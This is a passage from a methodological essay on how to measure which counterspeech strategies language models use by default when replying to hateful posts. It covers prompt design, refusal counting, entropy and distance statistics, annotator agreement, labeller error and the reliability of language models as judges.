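For a user who wants to convince onlookers that a stereotype is wrong, simply denouncing it is probably a poor choice. The crowd workers' choices and the ratings in *Echoes of Norms* both favour replies that give reasons, but they measure how good a reply seems, not whether it changed anyone's view of the group.

These experiments give no good reason to think that denouncing is worse than the alternatives at changing the author's behaviour. Even the perspective messages produced only about one extra deletion for every 28 replies, and the experiment could not reliably distinguish their effect from that of disapproval. None of the three field experiments tested a reply that argued against the particular stereotype, which is the strategy that critics of the default recommend.

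The case for denouncing is strongest when the audience is the people under attack, but none of these studies measured how replies affected them. A model that denounces by default might serve them well even if its replies bore other readers.

Since models seldom use denunciation alone, an experiment could test its effect by removing it from half of a model's ordinary replies, keeping the length the same, and showing both versions to onlookers and members of the group under attack. If onlookers found the replies without denunciation more convincing but members of the group felt less supported by them, then including denunciation by default would work worse for onlookers and better for the group.

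## How to measure a default strategy

Repeating the 2023 experiment unchanged on current models would leave too many questions unanswered, because Mun and colleagues gave each model a single prompt, let GPT-4 write longer replies than those in Multitarget-CONAN, and relied on GPT-4 to label the results. The prompting and the reply length are easy to fix. The labelling is harder, and their own test of it casts doubt on the denouncing rates.

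### Collecting the replies

A default that appears under only one wording of the prompt may be a product of that wording, so an evaluation needs several neutral prompts, the same ones for every model. Five paraphrases would probably be enough, such as "Write counterspeech to this post" and "How would you answer this if you disagreed with it?" Only some should call the post hateful, to show how much that judgement affects the reply.

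Sampling settings also affect how strong a default looks. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. A value below 1, such as the 0.7 that Mun and colleagues used, favours words that were already likely, so a default will usually look somewhat stronger than it would at 1.

The posts should target several groups and include both open hatred and prejudice expressed civilly, because GPT-4's reported rate of denouncing varied so much between these two kinds of post. With 200 posts, five prompts and four replies to each combination, a model would write 4,000 replies.

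Some responses will be refusals, which should be counted separately. If a model refuses 20 of 100 requests and denounces the post in 48 of the other 80, it denounces in 48% of its responses but in 60% of the replies it writes. Using the 48% figure would make a model that refuses often seem less inclined to denounce than it is. Models may also refuse most often on the worst posts, so a comparison with people should use only posts that both answered. Replies that agree with the post also need their own category.

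Length is awkward to control because a word limit is itself an instruction. The simplest solution is to run each neutral prompt once without a limit, to see what users normally get, and once with a limit close to the length of the human replies.

The human replies should come from the same setting as the model's. According to Bonaldi and colleagues, replies collected from social media are real and varied but often break the guidelines that counterspeech groups write for their members. Crowd workers can supply many replies, but these are simple, while experts write the most varied and complex replies at the highest cost. None of these sources is a neutral standard for a model. The closest match would be people who receive the same posts, request and word limit as the model. Several people should answer each post, to measure how much human replies to a single post vary.

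The other conditions then use the same posts:

| Condition | What the prompt adds | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | The default |
| Neutral, short | A word limit | The difference from people |
| Named strategy | The name and definition of one strategy, each in turn | Compliance |
| Examples | Three example posts with replies | The effect of examples |
| Both | Examples and a named strategy | Whether examples improve compliance |

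In the last two conditions, the evaluator should draw a new set of examples for each post and shuffle them. Otherwise the evaluation would measure the effect of three particular replies.

### Shares, entropy and distance

Suppose for now that each reply has one main strategy, and that a hypothetical model denounces in 60% of its replies, corrects a fact in 25%, asks a question in 10% and gives a counterexample in 5%. These shares are the most important result, and each needs a confidence interval. If the 4,000 replies were independent, the 95% interval for the 60% share would be about ±1.5 percentage points. But the replies respond to only 200 posts, with 20 replies per post. If the post completely determined the strategy, there would effectively be only 200 observations, and the interval would be about ±7 points. Resampling whole posts, each with all its replies, gives an interval that accounts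 for the similarity between replies to the same post.

Entropy summarises how evenly a model spreads its replies across strategies:

H = −Σₛ pₛ log₂ pₛ

Here pₛ is the share of strategy s. For the invented model, the four terms are 0.44, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.22, which add up to 1.49 bits. The maximum for four strategies is 2 bits, when each has a share of 25%, and the minimum is 0, when the model always uses the same one.

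Entropy doesn't depend on which strategy is the common one. A model that gave counterexamples 60% of the time and denounced 5% of the time would also score 1.49. A measure of distance from people's replies helps here:

D = ½ Σₛ |pₛ(model) − pₛ(people)|

If people's shares are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the differences are 30, 5, 10 and 15 points, and D is 30%. At least 30% of the model's replies would then have to use a different strategy for its shares to match people's. Two random halves of the human replies will also differ a little, so D should be compared with the distance between those halves. A large D isn't necessarily a fault, since the people may have been poor counterspeakers.

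### Variety across posts and within a post

Two models can use each strategy equally often overall and still behave very differently. Given the same 100 posts repeatedly, one might always denounce the same 60, correct the same 25, question the same 10 and answer the same 5 with a counterexample. The other might choose a strategy at random for every post, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

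| | Entropy of all replies | Average entropy for one post | Chance that two replies to a post use the same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy fixed by the post | 1.49 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Strategy random on every post | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits | 43.5% |

Someone who asked the first model for another reply would get the same strategy every time, although its replies look varied when pooled. An evaluation with one reply per post can't tell these models apart. The general relationship is

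H(strategy) = average H(strategy | post) + I(strategy; post)

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the post reduces uncertainty about the strategy. It is 1.49 bits for the first model and 0 for the second. A high value may mean that the model adapts sensibly, or that it has a separate default for each topic, such as denouncing every post about race. Breaking down the share of each strategy by topic and kind of post would help to distinguish these two cases.

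Entropy calculated from a few replies tends to be too low, because four replies will often miss a strategy with a 5% share. The chance that two replies use the same strategy is easier to estimate, because it requires only counting matching pairs and small samples don't bias the estimate.

### Replies with several strategies

Replies often combine strategies, so a labeller should record every strategy in a reply. The evaluation can then report the share of replies that contain each strategy, the average number of strategies per reply, and the most common combinations. The combinations matter because a reply that only denounces is very different from one that denounces and then argues, and the separate shares can't distinguish them.

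In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) published data that show the difference. Five trained annotators labelled 2,728 replies from Multitarget-CONAN for four strategies: presenting facts, showing empathy, pointing out hypocrisy, and denouncing, which here included warnings. The replies averaged about 1.1 strategies each, and about a tenth had none. Annotators found denouncing in 551 replies, of which 181 also presented facts, 92 showed empathy and 35 pointed out hypocrisy. No more than 27 of the 2,728 replies had three strategies, so between 243 and 270 of the 551 must have used denouncing alone. That is about 10% of all the replies.

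Entropy can be calculated for combinations too, but there are so many of them that estimating it requires many more replies. Reporting the five or ten most common combinations is often more useful.

### Requested and delivered strategies

The named-strategy condition gives a table of what the prompt asked for against what the model wrote. Here is an invented one, again with one main strategy per reply:

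| Requested | Denounces | Corrects | Asks a question | Gives a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Denouncing | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Correction | 20% | 75% | 3% | 2% |
| Question | 35% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Counterexample | 30% | 25% | 5% | 40% |

The compliance rates are on the diagonal and range from 95% to 40%. They need to be compared with the first row. Asking for denouncing and asking for a counterexample each raise the requested strategy's share by 35 points, but the model was already denouncing most of the time before it was asked. The other cells show what the model does when it fails to comply. When asked for a question, it usually denounces instead. When asked for a counterexample, it often writes a correction, which is closer to what was requested.

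A single score doesn't show whether a model left out a strategy it was asked to use or added one it wasn't. Zheng and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on whether they used the requested strategies and no others in replies of fewer than 50 words. They scored each strategy with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for replies that should contain the strategy with the F1 score for those that shouldn't. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. For denouncing, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.70.

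Suppose half of the prompts request denouncing. One model denounces in 90% of its replies when asked and in 50% when not asked. Another denounces in 50% when asked and in 10% when not asked. Both get a macro-F1 of 0.69, although the first often denounces without being asked and the second often fails to denounce when asked. The published scores don't show which of these the 15 models resemble, but each model's two percentages would.

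### How well people agree on the labels

All these measures depend on someone being able to tell which strategies a reply contains. Poudhar, Konstas and Abercrombie (2024), in *A Strategy Labelled Dataset of Counterspeech*, found that this takes training. To label the strategies in 1,000 pairs from Multitarget-CONAN, they first asked ten annotators, mostly non-experts, to give 350 of the replies one label each. Two annotators chose the same label only 37.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

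Six annotators said denouncing was the most confusing strategy, and they often mistook it for "shaming and labelling". The researchers merged the two categories, added one for questions and trained two of the annotators, partly by translating difficult terms into their native language. These two annotators labelled the same 100 replies before and after the changes, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.12 to 0.58.

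For the full dataset, the trained pair agreed on 67.9% of replies, with a kappa of 0.56. Agreement was highest for questions, at 0.72, and lowest for denouncing, at 0.52. Questions are easy to recognise by their form, but denouncing can overlap with other strategies. In the researchers' example of denouncing, a statement that everyone has the right to be here is followed by the sentence "Discrimination based on identity is harmful and unjust". An annotator could reasonably label this reply as support for the people under attack.

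Poudhar and colleagues allowed one label per reply, so they had to label a reply that both denounced and corrected as one or the other. Their most common label was fact-checking, whereas Mun and colleagues found mostly alternate qualities and denouncing in replies from the same dataset. These results may be compatible, because "many women are profound" could count as a simple correction in one scheme and an alternate quality in the other.

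GPT-3.5 did moderately well at reproducing the majority label, with an F1 of 0.62 on 700 replies. The paper compares this with a baseline that always picks the most common label, and reports an F1 of 0.57 for that baseline, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.10. The comparison doesn't help because F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall.

### Labeller error and the denouncing gap

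Mun and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a labeller on 200 replies, 100 from each of their datasets, which three of the researchers had labelled by hand. GPT-4 got an F1 of 0.46 for denouncing, while a labeller that always answered "no" would have scored 0.44. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.47.

Two rates determine how such errors affect a count. Sensitivity is the share of denouncing replies that the labeller catches, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unmarked. The share of replies marked as denouncing is

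marked share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If the two rates are the same for people's replies and a model's, subtracting one marked share from the other gives

marked gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The paper reports a recall of 0.57 for denouncing. Recall normally means sensitivity alone, which would be 0 for a rule that always answers "no" and 1 for a rule that always answers "yes". The same table gives both rules a recall of 0.5, so the 0.57 must be the average of sensitivity and specificity. Their sum is therefore about 1.14, which makes the multiplier about 0.14.

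If the labeller was as accurate as the test found, and made the same errors on people's and models' replies, it could produce a gap of at most about 14 points, even if the true gap were 100. The reported gaps are 23 points on ChangeMyView (55.6% against 32.6%) and 49 on Multitarget-CONAN (96.9% against 48.3%). Either the labeller made different errors on the two groups of replies, or the test's estimate of the labeller's accuracy was wrong.

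Chance could explain some of the conflict, because the test set was small. Allowing for sampling error, the multiplier could be as high as about 0.30. A marked gap of 23 points would then require a true gap of nearly 80 points, and a marked gap of 49 points would still be impossible.

The other scores make the conflict worse. If the researchers calculated them on all 200 replies together, the following counts reproduce the reported precision, recall and F1:

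| | GPT-4 marked as denouncing | GPT-4 did not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found denouncing | 31 | 11 |
| Experts did not | 94 | 64 |

On this reconstruction, GPT-4 marked 125 replies as denouncing, while the experts marked only 42. It marked 74% of the replies the experts considered denouncing and 59% of the others, so it should mark between 59% and 74% of any set of replies. But the reported shares run from 32% to 97%. In the main analysis, GPT-4 marked 34% of the human-written comments from ChangeMyView and 48% of the human-written replies from Multitarget-CONAN. At those rates, it would have marked about 82 replies in a test set with 100 of each, rather than 125. Perhaps the prompt or settings changed between the test and the main analysis, or the researchers combined the scores in some other way.

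GPT-4 may still have denounced more than people did. The labeller may have exaggerated a real difference because GPT-4's denunciations were more explicit and so easier to detect. Or it may have mislabelled GPT-4's polite moral language as denouncing, in which case much of the difference could be false. The test can't settle this because it included no replies by GPT-4 or Alpaca. The reported denouncing rates are therefore poor estimates of how often either model denounced.

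A comparison with Zheng and colleagues' annotations suggests that GPT-4 labels too many replies as denouncing. Their annotators found denouncing in 20% of their Multitarget-CONAN replies, even with warnings included, whereas GPT-4 found it in 48.3% of Mun and colleagues' sample. The samples and definitions differ, but over-labelling by GPT-4 would produce a difference in this direction.

The finding about counterexamples is better supported. GPT-4 labelled that strategy best, with an average recall of 0.80, so the multiplier is 0.60. The 12-point gap between people and GPT-4 on ChangeMyView is well below the ceiling of 60 points, and if error rates are equal, the true gap is about 20 points. That assumption is still untested, but this result doesn't contradict it.

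A new evaluation can avoid the problem by having experts label a random sample of replies from every source, including people, each model and each condition, without knowing who wrote them. This gives separate error rates for each source, and the marked share can then be corrected:

true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If both rates are 90% and the labeller marks 60% of replies, the corrected share is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The correction also increases uncertainty. An error of 2 points in the marked share becomes 2.5 points with this labeller, but about 14 points with a labeller whose multiplier is 0.14. The experts' labels alone are better than correcting the output of a labeller that weak. With 300 expert labels from different posts, a share of 60% would have an interval of about ±5.5 points.

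### When rankings are enough

Zheng and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *Rankings Matter More Than Scores*, argue that a labeller with imperfect scores can still be useful for comparing models. They trained a classifier for each strategy and one for a reply's stance towards the hateful author. Six models then wrote 1,000 replies for each classifier to label, and two experts labelled 100 of each model's replies. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the classifier and the experts would rank the six models in the same order of compliance.

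They measured how closely two rankings of the models agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Six models make 15 pairs, so two rankings that disagree on only one pair have a τ of 0.87.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 on human-labelled test replies | τ with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Facts | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 0.64 | 0.87 |
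| Empathy | 0.81 | Not significant |
| Stance | 0.75 | Not significant |

The hypocrisy classifier ranked the models well even though it was the worst at labelling single replies. The empathy classifier was much better at labelling replies, but its rankings of the models were unreliable. The researchers suggest that empathy overlapped too much with other strategies.

Ranking models correctly is not enough to establish a default. A classifier that adds 20 percentage points to every model's denouncing rate would still rank the models correctly, but it would make them all seem to denounce more than people do. The experiment ranked only models, so it didn't test for this error. A simple extension would be to add people's replies as a seventh "model" and check whether the classifier ranks them correctly too.

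The rankings also depended on who supplied the training labels. The researchers trained separate classifiers on each annotator's labels and used them to rank the 15 models. For denouncing, four of the five resulting rankings correlated strongly with the ranking from the classifier trained on everyone's labels (weighted τ between 0.70 and 0.86). The fifth was almost unrelated to it (τ = 0.02).

Measured agreement can also be higher than agreement in practice. The two experts had a kappa of 0.90 for denouncing, far higher than that of Poudhar and colleagues' annotators. But the experts had first discussed a tenth of the replies, and half of the replies came from prompts that requested denouncing, which probably made many denunciations obvious. Replies to a neutral prompt are probably harder to label.

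### Why overlap and quality scores miss a default

Many studies of counterspeech don't label strategies. They often compare a model's reply with a human reference, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. Like word-based measures of diversity, these provide little information about strategy. If the reference is a denunciation, as some in Multitarget-CONAN are, a model can raise its score by denouncing in similar words.

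They are also poor measures of quality. Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, criticised them for relying on superficial comparisons. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, found that these measures correlated poorly with human judgements.

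The largest test of automatic metrics against human ratings is in *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Five people with research experience in the field rated 7,926 replies by five systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each reply for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness (whether someone could post it without editing). The average rank correlation with these ratings was −0.07 for the strictest version of BLEU, 0.15 for a common version of ROUGE and 0.19 for BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as words.

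GPT-4 did better as a judge, with an average correlation of 0.43 from a plain instruction and 0.58 after calibration. To calibrate it, Hengle and colleagues had it draft scoring steps from examples that experts had rated. They kept the drafts whose scores best matched the experts' scores, then had GPT-4 revise them using the cases where the two differed most.

Even perfect quality ratings would miss a default, because none of the four dimensions records what kind of move a reply makes. Combining them can also reward a particular default. Hengle and colleagues propose an overall score that averages the dimensions on a five-point scale, with aggressiveness reversed. Consider a polite denunciation and a blunt counterexample:

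| | Relevance | Aggressiveness, reversed | Coherence | Suitableness, rescaled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite denunciation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Blunt counterexample | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |

The ratings are invented, but they show how a developer who chose models by this score could pick one that denounces politely and rarely argues.

Comparing a model's scores with and without a named strategy doesn't show which strategy it uses by default. In *CrowdCounter*, asking Llama 2 for a contradiction raised its average score for argument by 37% and its score for being counterspeech by 32%. These increases suggest that the instruction had some effect, but they don't measure how many of the replies written without it already contradicted the post.

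### Language models as judges

Experts are expensive to hire and have to read a great deal of hate speech, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge replies. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, compared 12 open-weight models with the experts from *CSEval*. The models had 7 billion to 141 billion parameters and judged only replies written by people.

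When the models scored one reply at a time, their agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.19 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. When they chose the better of two replies to the same message, or declared a tie, the highest kappa was 0.25. Qwen 2.5 72B achieved both results when rating coherence. Inferring its preferences from its separate scores for each reply raised its kappa for pairs to 0.35. Neither longer instructions nor examples consistently improved agreement.

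Four of the 12 models gave every reply the lowest score in nearly all their tests. The experts were almost as severe, giving 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence. Such a narrow range makes a high kappa hard to reach. The models did somewhat better at ranking the replies, with rank correlations up to 0.43.

The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On the coherence of the same paired replies, OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.21 with the experts. Models with similar training may misjudge replies in the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

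*Deconstructing Stereotypes* supports the scores from its three model judges partly by showing that the judges agreed with one another. Two of the three had also written replies for the experiment. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was among the four models that gave nearly every reply the same score in Alali and colleagues' test. It may have done better in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, where the prompt told judges to use the full scale. The study's human ratings are better evidence for its main finding.

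Alali and colleagues tested judgements of quality, which are more subjective than deciding whether a reply contains a question. They also tested only open models, all from early 2025 or before. A current model might label strategies well, particularly if it has to quote the words that justify each label, but this needs to be checked on replies by models as well as by humans. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested models as judges of debate speeches, strong judges gave speeches by GPT-4.1 higher scores than those by expert human debaters. The speeches may have deserved the higher scores, but if a labeller also responds differently to fluent machine prose, a test on human replies alone will not show how often it labels a model's reply as a denunciation when it isn't one.
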